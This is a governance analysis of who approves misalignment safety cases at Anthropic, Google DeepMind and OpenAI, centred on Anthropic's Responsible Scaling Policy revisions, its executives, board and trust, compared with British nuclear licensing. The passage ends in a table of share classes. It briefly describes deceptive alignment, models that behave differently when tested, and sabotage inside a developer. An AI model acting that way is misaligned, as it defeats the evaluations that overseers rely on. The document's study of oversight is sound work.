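# Who approves misalignment safety cases at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

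## Safety cases and what it means to approve one

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build some of the most capable AI models, and each has published a policy on how it will keep those models from causing severe harm. AI developers began publishing such policies in September 2023, and twelve had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Many of the harms in these policies involve a person using a model to do something harmful, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A misaligned model, which pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers did not intend, can cause harm without anyone misusing it. In one form of misalignment, which METR lists as deceptive alignment, a model appears to share its developers' objectives while they monitor it but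 secretly pursues conflicting ones.

A developer that wants to keep training, using or selling a model needs a reason to believe that misalignment will not lead to disaster. A misalignment safety case sets out that reason in writing. At Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, people inside the company first decide whether the case is good enough.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from engineering, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics at the time objected that the older method of checking a design against fixed rules gave companies little reason to think through everything that might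 go wrong.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The burden of proof is on the author of the safety case, because the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Good test results alone are not enough, since a safety case must also explain why those results are reassuring.

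The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain. Its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, includes a sample claim that reactor fuel will contain its radioactive products, both in normal operation and in the faults that engineers anticipate. Arguments link that claim to evidence such as engineering calculations, experiments and operating experience.

A misalignment case can have the same shape. Imagine a company whose top-level claim is that its own engineers can use a new model to write software for six months without the model causing severe harm through goals nobody gave it. The support might look like this:

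| Supporting argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model is not capable of serious sabotage. | Evaluators instructed it to sabotage a test system, and it failed. |
| If it tried, the company would catch it in time. | Staff planted sabotage attempts in its work and counted how many the monitoring system flagged. |
| It is not inclined to try. | Researchers gave it tempting opportunities to misbehave and examined its internal workings. |

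Buhl and colleagues call these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. They add a fourth, deference, which relies on other AI systems' judgment that the model is safe. A reviewer has to check that the arguments, if true, would establish the claim and that the evidence supports them, which may mean rerunning some of the tests.

Some rows are easier to review than others. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but saw no established methods for supporting the others. Inability arguments also expire, because a model that keeps improving will eventually be capable of the harm. A model may also change its behaviour to pass a test. This especially weakens arguments in the third row, because a model that hides bad aims can produce the same results as one that has none. Approving a misalignment case therefore takes more judgement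 than approving a bridge calculation, so it matters a lot who approves it.

Approval also depends on what the approver takes "safe enough" to mean. Buhl and colleagues sketch an absolute limit, under which a system fails if its yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher. A developer could instead consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rival models already carry a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in 1,000, and that a new model would add one in 100,000. The new model would raise the existing risk by only 1%, but its own risk would be 100 times the absolute limit. Two conscientious approvers could therefore read the same case and reach opposite decisions. If every developer considers only marginal risk, the total risk can keep rising even though each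 approval looks sound.

### How a nuclear operator gets permission

In the industries where safety cases developed, one organisation writes the safety case and another approves it. *Permissioning and licensing*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes regimes in which certain dangerous work can start or continue only once the regulator has consented, issued a licence or accepted a safety case. Offshore oil and gas operators prepare safety cases under this system. Buhl and colleagues report similar arrangements for railways and onshore petrochemical plants.

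The division of labour is clearest in nuclear power. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) restates that the operator writes and owns the safety case. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) sets out the hold points, stages at which work stops until the regulator allows it to continue. These typically include pouring the first safety-related concrete, bringing nuclear fuel onto the site and starting the first chain reaction. At each hold point, the operator typically submits a safety case, and ONR gives permission if it judges the case adequate. A company that is refused a site licence has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask for a review of how ONR reached the decision or seek judicial review.

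ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) describes one such decision. The operator, EDF, shut the reactor down on 22 May 2026 for refuelling and maintenance, as it does every 18 months, and needed ONR's consent to restart it. Inspectors from six specialisms reviewed the work. During the shutdown, sensors had indicated a loose part in a steam generator, but EDF searched and found no loose part, no damage and no clear cause for the alarm. EDF argued that running the reactor still fell within its existing safety case, and it offered the reactor's operators extra guidance for the restart. ONR's specialists accepted this, and also accepted that EDF would finish four outstanding leak tests before or during the return to service. The project inspector recommended consent. Evidence generally has gaps, and in this case inspectors who did not work for EDF decided that the gaps were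 tolerable.

An approval can also be limited to a short period. ONR let EDF restart a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland for about four months of operation, after cracks in its graphite core had forced a shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy gets go-ahead to restart Hunterston B Reactor 4*.

A safety case can still be unreliable. ONR's guide for inspectors lists failures identified in Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases written to show that an aircraft was safe when they should have looked for ways in which it was not. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed. The guide also repeats safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning that organisations too often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill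 to challenge it. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believed. Regulators can add to the paperwork. In June 2026 ONR replaced two of its guides with one shorter text, after a government-commissioned taskforce called for less duplication, and said it wanted safety cases to be working tools for operators again.

### When the developer is also the judge

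Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. In their version for an AI company that regulates itself, one team writes the case, a second team reviews and approves it, and senior management decides how to act on it. All three steps can therefore take place inside the company that gains from a launch.

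There are reasons to let companies approve their own safety cases, at least for a time. AI developers know more about their models than any outsider, and know it earlier. The technology changes too fast for fixed rules to keep up. A regulator that depends on companies for information may defer to them, and one without enough expert staff will let weak cases through. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge these problems but still see a role for government. For companies that review their own cases, they recommend having separate parts of the organisation write, review and stress-test them, and bringing in third parties. These measures help with honest mistakes but do less to counter a shared interest in approval, since separate teams can still answer to the same executive.

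Feakins and colleagues also object that work on AI safety cases concentrates on the moment of deployment, whereas in aerospace or nuclear power a safety case is developed alongside the system from its first design. Aircraft engines are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and the final tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. An approver who first reviews an AI model when it is finished can accept or reject it, but it is too late to ask for a different design.

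### Approval, oversight and veto

People use "sign-off" loosely for three different powers. Approval is permission that a project needs to proceed. A veto is the power to stop a project. If the person holding the power does nothing, a project that needs approval waits, while one subject only to a veto continues. Oversight is the right to be informed and to ask questions, and it changes the outcome only if someone who can approve or veto the project listens.

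ONR has both of the stronger powers. Under the standard conditions in its *Licence condition handbook* (2017), ONR can specify that a reactor must not restart after a periodic shutdown without its consent, which is approval. It can also order an operator to shut down a running plant, which is a veto, and the plant then stays off until ONR consents to a restart.

British nuclear operators must also keep a nuclear safety committee, which has neither power. The committee is the closest nuclear counterpart to the internal safety groups at AI companies, so it is a useful test case for the four questions applied to each approver in the following sections. The answers for the committee come from the licence conditions and ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide*.

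1. Who appoints the body, and who can remove its members? The operator appoints at least seven people, of whom at least one must be independent of its operations. ONR can object to any member, who then has to leave.
2. Who can overrule it, and in which direction? The operator can reject the committee's advice, and so turn its no into a yes. It cannot do so quietly, because it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.
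3. What does it see? ONR expects operators to bring it their safety cases and their most safety-significant plant modifications. ONR receives a full record of each meeting within 14 days.
4. What can it stop? Nothing, on its own authority. It may advise the operator to reject a safety submission, but ONR does not want operators to ask it for approval, which could compromise its role as an adviser.

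For an AI company, the fourth question covers three stages: training a model, deploying it internally, and releasing it. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. This matters for misalignment because a model with access to its developer's code and computers could do damage there before release, when someone whose authority begins at release could not yet intervene.

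The direction in the second question is easy to overlook. Two companies could both leave release decisions to the chief executive. At one, a board can reverse a release but cannot order one. At the other, a safety adviser gives an opinion that the chief executive is free to ignore.

| Chief executive | Second body | With the board | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Objects | The model goes out, and the board withdraws it | The model goes out and stays out |
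| No | In favour | No release | No release |

The two arrangements differ only in the first row, which is the dangerous one. Suppose the chief executive wrongly approves one unsafe model in five, and the second body also misses one in five. If their mistakes are independent, one unsafe model in 25 stays on the market with a board, compared with one in five with an adviser whom the chief executive always ignores. But the mistakes may well not be independent. A board that knows only what the chief executive tells it will tend to miss the same models, which brings its protection closer to that of the ignored adviser. The board also acts after release, when the harm may already have happened, and its power over releases does not cover internal deployment. A board that could approve models the chief executive had rejected would be worse on this count than no second body, because it would open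 another route to release.

Approving a safety case means something different at each of the three companies. Anthropic writes a recurring Risk Report, Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches a set capability threshold, and OpenAI has a staff group that reviews safety evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

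## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's account of its models' risks is good enough to proceed on. The officer is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. The two already had this power before Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but the rewrite changed the document they review and what happens if they reject it.

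### From the affirmative case to the Risk Report

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in May 2025 and tied safeguards to capability thresholds. The most important threshold for misalignment, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. A model doing that job would need roughly the same access as a researcher, and Anthropic was concerned that it could use that access for sabotage.

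Once a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to meet a security standard for protecting the model from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. It also had to make a misalignment safety case, which it called an "affirmative case". This had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them "to acceptable levels". It would draw on evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, and on safeguards such as monitoring.

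Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the duty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and that a "strong argument" for safety is among the recommendations for the industry. On misalignment, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, recommends arguing that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but does not guarantee it. It does firmly commit to publishing Risk Reports.

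| | Affirmative case (version 2.2) | Risk Report (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| When it is due | When a model can automate entry-level research | Every three to six months |
| Models covered | Those past the threshold | All public models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks |
| What Anthropic must explain | How it has made the risks acceptable | How large the risks are, and whether the benefits justify them |
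| If the explanation fails | Anthropic restricts deployment and further scaling | No fixed consequence |

The approvers' task changes in the last two rows. Reviewers of an affirmative case had to decide whether the risk was acceptable, and the policy specified what would happen if they decided it wasn't. A Risk Report can be sound even if it concludes that the risk is high. Suppose one put the yearly chance of catastrophic sabotage at one in 1,000 (an invented figure). The approvers could agree with the estimate, decide that the model's benefits justify the risk, and proceed, because the policy sets no level of risk at which they have to stop.

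However, Anthropic must write a Risk Report whatever it thinks of its models, whereas it could have left the affirmative case unwritten for as long as it judged that no model had crossed the threshold. The report must also discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations and whether it meets the matching standards, so the "strong argument" remains a benchmark.

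In practice, the misalignment part of a Risk Report can look much like a safety case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an inability argument. The third is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across its whole behaviour without Anthropic knowing. The evidence for this is experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their alignment. Other claims concern whether monitoring and restrictions would prevent catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

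Anthropic is not equally confident in all eight. It says that if a model had this pervasive hidden misalignment, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The safety case therefore depends heavily on the third claim, a trustworthiness argument, and an approver who doubts that claim is left with much weaker support for the case.

Approving a Risk Report also does not mean approving each launch, because Anthropic does not publish a report with every model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it judges that an internal model's misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish its analysis. Staff may already be using the model by then. The next Risk Report must discuss whether such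 decisions still seem reasonable. The August report also describes a review before internal deployment, but the policy has no separate procedure for one. The policy gives the officer a general duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger depends on every leading developer, so if one company alone paused to add protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing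 development*.

A second problem was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund note that this could give a misleading picture of the risk. An executive who judges whether a model is dangerous should not have to worry that answering yes honestly will halt the company. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

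The competition argument is a reason to drop the pause that follows a failed affirmative case, since pausing lets rivals get ahead. It is a weaker reason to drop the case itself, which takes comparatively little effort to write and isn't made harder by rivals' behaviour. Risk Reports fit this reasoning fairly well, because they keep most of the analysis and remove the automatic pause. But they also drop the requirement to show that the risk is acceptable, which Anthropic could have kept as a published test even without promising to pause.

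The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world by doing so. Williams and Freund at first disliked the loss of the pause commitment but came to favor the rewrite on balance. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to be honest about that than to retain a promise nobody would carry out. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit commitment would have drawn far more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report.

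Anthropic still commits to delay under two conditions, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past its automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. If all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments for such models, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic warns that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether these conditions hold.

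### How the two executives decide

Version 2.2 required two decisions, each with its own document. In a Capability Report, Anthropic argued that a model was still far enough below a threshold. If it could not show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, and then argue in a Safeguards Report that the required protections were in place. The affirmative case had no approval procedure of its own, but Anthropic listed it among the required safeguards, so it would presumably have followed the same procedure as the Safeguards Report.

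Both reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would "make the ultimate determination" and "decide any deployment-related issues". Staff and outside experts gave feedback, generally to improve the method for next time, but on "high-stakes issues" the two executives would "likely" ask for it before deciding. If they chose to proceed, they told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first.

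Under version 3.4 there is one document and a better sequence:

1. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report.
2. Colleagues comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic will usually also consult trusted outsiders.
3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the officer "for final review and approval". They again "make the ultimate determination", now on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on "any downstream deployment or development plans".
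4. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback.

The most useful change, in the second step, is that the people deciding now routinely receive criticism with the report, before they make the decision. The word "development" also matters because it extends their authority to training and to unreleased models. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

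Neither version has a rule for disagreements between the two executives. The wording suggests that both must approve a model, since "the CEO and RSO" make the determination together and the officer's listed duties include approving development and deployment decisions. But the policy also describes the officer as "a designated member of staff", and chief executives normally give staff instructions, so it is unclear whether a model would go ahead if Amodei approved it and the officer did not.

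The power to interpret the policy might settle whether both the officer and the chief executive must approve. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic undertook to resolve unintended ambiguities by following the judgement of the officer "or" the chief executive, but did not specify whose judgement would prevail if they differed. Version 3.4 omits that footnote but still lists judgement calls on interpretation among the officer's duties. An officer who insisted that both approvals were necessary would therefore have some support in the text, though he might not be able to enforce that reading. Unlike a British nuclear operator that rejects its safety committee's advice, Anthropic has no explicit duty to report the officer's dissent, even to its own board.

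The officer has also lost an express power to slow training, and the powers he can now use alone mostly concern disclosure. Under version 2.2, he could order a full assessment of any model at his own discretion. If a model was just below a threshold, he could also limit how much further Anthropic trained it until stronger protections were ready. Anthropic removed both powers along with the testing schedule they belonged to. Under version 3.4, the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can declare that the public version of a Risk Report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. If the report covers a highly capable model, that declaration forces an outside review.

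### The officer's other duties and interests

Besides approving decisions, the officer proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, and oversees how Anthropic implements it, including whether the work has enough resources. Staff can report possible breaches to him or to others. The same person therefore helps write the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and hears complaints about breaches, which is a lot to combine in one post. The job description has narrowed. In version 2.2 the officer was responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk", primarily through the policy, and in version 3.4 he is responsible for implementing the policy.

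Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, in October 2024 and appears to still hold the post. The policy doesn't name the officer. Neither version has a rule on who appoints or removes him, so nothing in the policy would prevent a chief executive from replacing an officer who kept refusing approval.

Kaplan is also Anthropic's chief science officer. He owns about 242 million shares, worth $14.3 billion at the price investors paid in spring 2026, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amodei's holding is worth about $14.2 billion. If a delayed release reduced the company's value by 1%, each of them would lose roughly $140 million on paper. Both also belong to the founders' company that will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote once Anthropic goes public (*Form S-1 Registration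 Statement*, Anthropic, 2026), although the trust elects most of the directors.

This arrangement has some advantages. Kaplan knows the technology, and a chief executive would find it harder to ignore a co-founder than a compliance manager hired from outside. The founders may also have less financial reason to accept dangerous risks, because a catastrophe would ruin the company's value and they have promised to give most of their wealth away. But Kaplan and Amodei co-founded Anthropic, hold almost equal stakes in it and rely on the same internal experts, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

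### February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

In the 10 February 2026 entry in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote, "Our determination is that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross this threshold." The threshold was AI R&D-4, and because Anthropic determined that the model did not cross it, the company did not have to make an affirmative case. Version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, assigned that determination to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The log entry does not include either person's name or record whether they agreed.

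According to the same entry, confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under version 2.2, a model counted as over a threshold unless Anthropic could show that it was safely below it. A strict approver might have decided that evidence this uncertain no longer met that standard.

Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The required security standard was also already in place, so declaring the threshold crossed would have added little work. The main difference was that an affirmative case, unlike a voluntary report, had to show that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level before the company could proceed.

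The old threshold lasted only two more weeks. Version 3.0 replaced it with a much higher one, about AI dramatically speeding up AI progress.

### November 2026: the acceleration threshold

The next determination appeared in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market flotation, an unusual place for a safety decision. The newsletter writer Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the 2 November version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. By 10 November it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", though it had not observed this in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical report released with that model and dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model itself had not met the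 threshold.

These statements are compatible because there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic can "observe or expect", provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so overall progress is ninefold. The pace has doubled if one year brings the 81-fold gain (9 × 9) that would normally take two. Anthropic compares the pace with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

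Allowing expectations to count makes sense because a company that waited for a benchmark to show faster progress would decide too late, after the research behind the new models was done. Anthropic had been close to the threshold for some time. Its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the unredacted version. But outsiders cannot check an expectation without the forecasts, and Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them or the date.

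Who made this determination is not public. In the passages Zinner quotes, Anthropic writes only "we", and he found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. Version 2.2 of the policy explicitly gave decisions about thresholds to the chief executive and the officer. Under version 3.4, they approve the Risk Report, which discusses thresholds, but there is no rule for who makes a determination between reports. The officer probably took part, because he has authority over how the policy applies, but this is an inference.

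Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything or seek new approval. Its plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and centralised logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems will search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will report on the results, with at least one outside reviewer. Version 2.2 had a comparable threshold, AI R&D-5, which used a different baseline for progress. Reaching AI R&D-5 would have required, at minimum, security against theft by governments, and Anthropic also expected to require an affirmative case.

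The determination could still matter for one of the conditional commitments to delay, under which Anthropic would hold back until it has a strong safety argument. That commitment applies if Anthropic both expects to build a highly capable model imminently and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

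Both determinations fit a criticism that Williams and Freund made of version 3.0 soon after it appeared. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, so in their view it will "effectively be grading its own homework" until outside review becomes routine. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later examined the August argument on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the trust has been able to request external reviews since April 2026. But these reviewers cannot withhold approval of a report. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could require its board to sign off before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. Version 3.4 requires the board's approval only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

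## Anthropic: the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Two bodies sit above the executives who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports. The board of directors oversees the company and can replace the chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of up to five outsiders who own no Anthropic shares, elects most of the directors and can remove them. Both bodies must approve one kind of Risk Report. The board can also intervene in other safety decisions, but the trust mostly has to act through the directors it elects.

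### What the two bodies must approve

The exception is when Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. In that case, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic introduced this rule in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, and kept it in version 3.4.

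This argument deserves stricter scrutiny because a company can use it to proceed with a model it would consider too dangerous if it were the only developer. The argument also gets easier to make as competitors get more careless, and every developer has an interest in believing it.

But the rule depends on the argument Anthropic uses, not on the size of the risk. Suppose two Risk Reports both put the yearly chance of catastrophic sabotage at one in 1,000 (an invented figure). One justifies proceeding by citing the model's benefits, and the other by citing more dangerous rivals. Only the second needs the approval of the board and the trust. What counts as "heavily" is also a matter of judgement, and the executives who approve the report will probably make that judgement first.

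Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, considers the rule a substantive safeguard but asks who ensures that Anthropic gets the approvals before going ahead. The timing is a problem because Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports, so the two bodies might not vote on a marginal-risk argument until customers are already using the model.

The rule is strong where it applies, because inaction by either body counts as a refusal. If the four current trustees split evenly, the report would presumably lack the trust's approval.

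Anthropic gave the trust three further powers in version 3.2 of the policy, effective 29 April 2026. The trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, approves Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, and is entitled to regular briefings from Anthropic. Without the second power, Anthropic could choose lenient reviewers. None of the three lets the trust reject a report, even if the reviewers are highly critical of it.

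The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. This may be its most important power over misalignment safety cases, because a change to the rules affects every later decision. When Anthropic dropped the affirmative case in February 2026, the change needed the board's approval. The trust was entitled to be consulted, but it could have blocked the change only through its directors.

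| Decision | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report relying heavily on marginal risk | Must approve | Must approve |
| Any other Risk Report | Receives it after the executives approve it | Receives it after the executives approve it |
| External review of a Risk Report | No special power over the choice of reviewers | Can request one, and approves the reviewers |
| Change to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Must approve | Anthropic consults it |
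| Training, internal deployment or release of a particular model | No required vote | No required vote |

The last row covers most of the moments when a misaligned model could do damage. The policy also no longer requires the executives to tell the board and the Trust before going ahead.

The board can still intervene when no vote is required. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a company's directors select and oversee its chief executive. They can therefore tell him to halt a training run or a launch, and replace him if he refuses. Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 of the policy that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, so directors who wanted a pause would not have to show that the policy required one. This power is only a veto, so the work continues unless a director raises the matter.

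The directors most likely to raise it sit on the board's safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of Anthropic's models. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust elected both. A committee of two directors with careers elsewhere will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to point out the weak parts of a safety case.

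The trust has no such general power over the company's work. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's stock market prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who objected to an ordinary launch could advise against it, but they could stop it only if directors agreed with them.

### How the trust chooses directors

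At most companies, shareholders elect the directors. Anthropic gave part of that right to the trust by creating a class of stock, Class T, when it completed its Series C funding round. The trust now holds the only Class T share. It cannot earn money from the share but can use it to elect and remove a majority of the seven directors.

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust gained the right to fill a majority of board seats in stages, as the company passed milestones based on time and on funds raised. The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives it time to press its directors to object.

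The directors the Trust elects have some legal room to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors could cite that purpose to justify either rejecting or approving a profitable launch, because they decide how to balance these interests.

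Existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with Anthropic, and each serves a one-year term. Management therefore has a say in who joins but no vote. Shareholders have no vote on trustees either. The trust had four members after its latest appointment, in October 2026:

| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
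| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve, appointed in July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and government adviser on defence and technology |

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, and the fifth seat has been empty since (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, so they lack the most obvious reason to favour a launch. But Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can go on to a senior job at the company, and a trustee who hoped for one would have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. There is no sign that this influenced Cuéllar. A waiting period between the two roles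 would reduce the concern.

Anthropic intends the trust to include knowledge of AI safety, but none of the four trustees comes from that field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be enough for many of its tasks, and a physicist is well placed to question an argument from experimental evidence. But a misalignment case can also depend on whether a model would behave the same way if it did not suspect it was being tested, and trustees without a background in AI safety will need help to judge that. They can get that help from external reviewers, whom they have the power to choose.

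### A board vote with one seat empty

A right to elect the majority of a board is worth less if the trust does not use all of it. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the seven seats as they stood on 7 October 2026:

| Elected by | Directors |
|---|---|
| Holders of common stock | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Investors holding preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi |
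| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one empty seat |

Under the company charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

Suppose a director thinks the safety case for a new model is too weak and proposes that Anthropic stop using it internally. The three directors from the trust agree, but the two Amodeis and Razavi want to keep using it.

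| Situation | For stopping | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trust seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Dario Amodei breaks the tie, and use continues |
| The trust has filled the seat, and the new director agrees | 4 | 3 | Use stops |
| The trust has filled the seat, but one of its directors disagrees | 3 | 4 | Use continues |
| One trust seat is empty, but Razavi changes her mind | 4 | 2 | Use stops |

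If one of the trust's four seats is empty, its directors cannot win a vote without support from a director whom someone else elected. Even with all four seats filled, they have a majority of only one, so they must be unanimous if the other three directors oppose them. If each of the four independently supported a justified halt nine times out of ten, all four would support it only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Directors who discuss a case together are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

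The conflict-of-interest condition probably changes less than it seems. If the board tied on removing Dario Amodei as chief executive, he would have an obvious conflict and could not break the tie. But a tied proposal would normally fail, so he would keep his job anyway.

A Risk Report that relies on marginal risk also needs the trust's approval. The chief executive could use his casting vote to win the board's approval, but he has no vote in the trust. In October 2026, the trust was therefore better able to stop such a report by withholding its own approval than through the directors it had elected.

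The trust could fix this weakness by filling the seat. It can also remove a director who, in its view, neglects safety. Either step takes time, during which staff could keep using the model. The trustees have to notice the problem, agree on a remedy and find a candidate, and the new director then has to persuade the board.

### What the flotation changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus, a document known as a Form S-1, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, as Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the structure in the prospectus, Anthropic has five classes of stock with very different votes:

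| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

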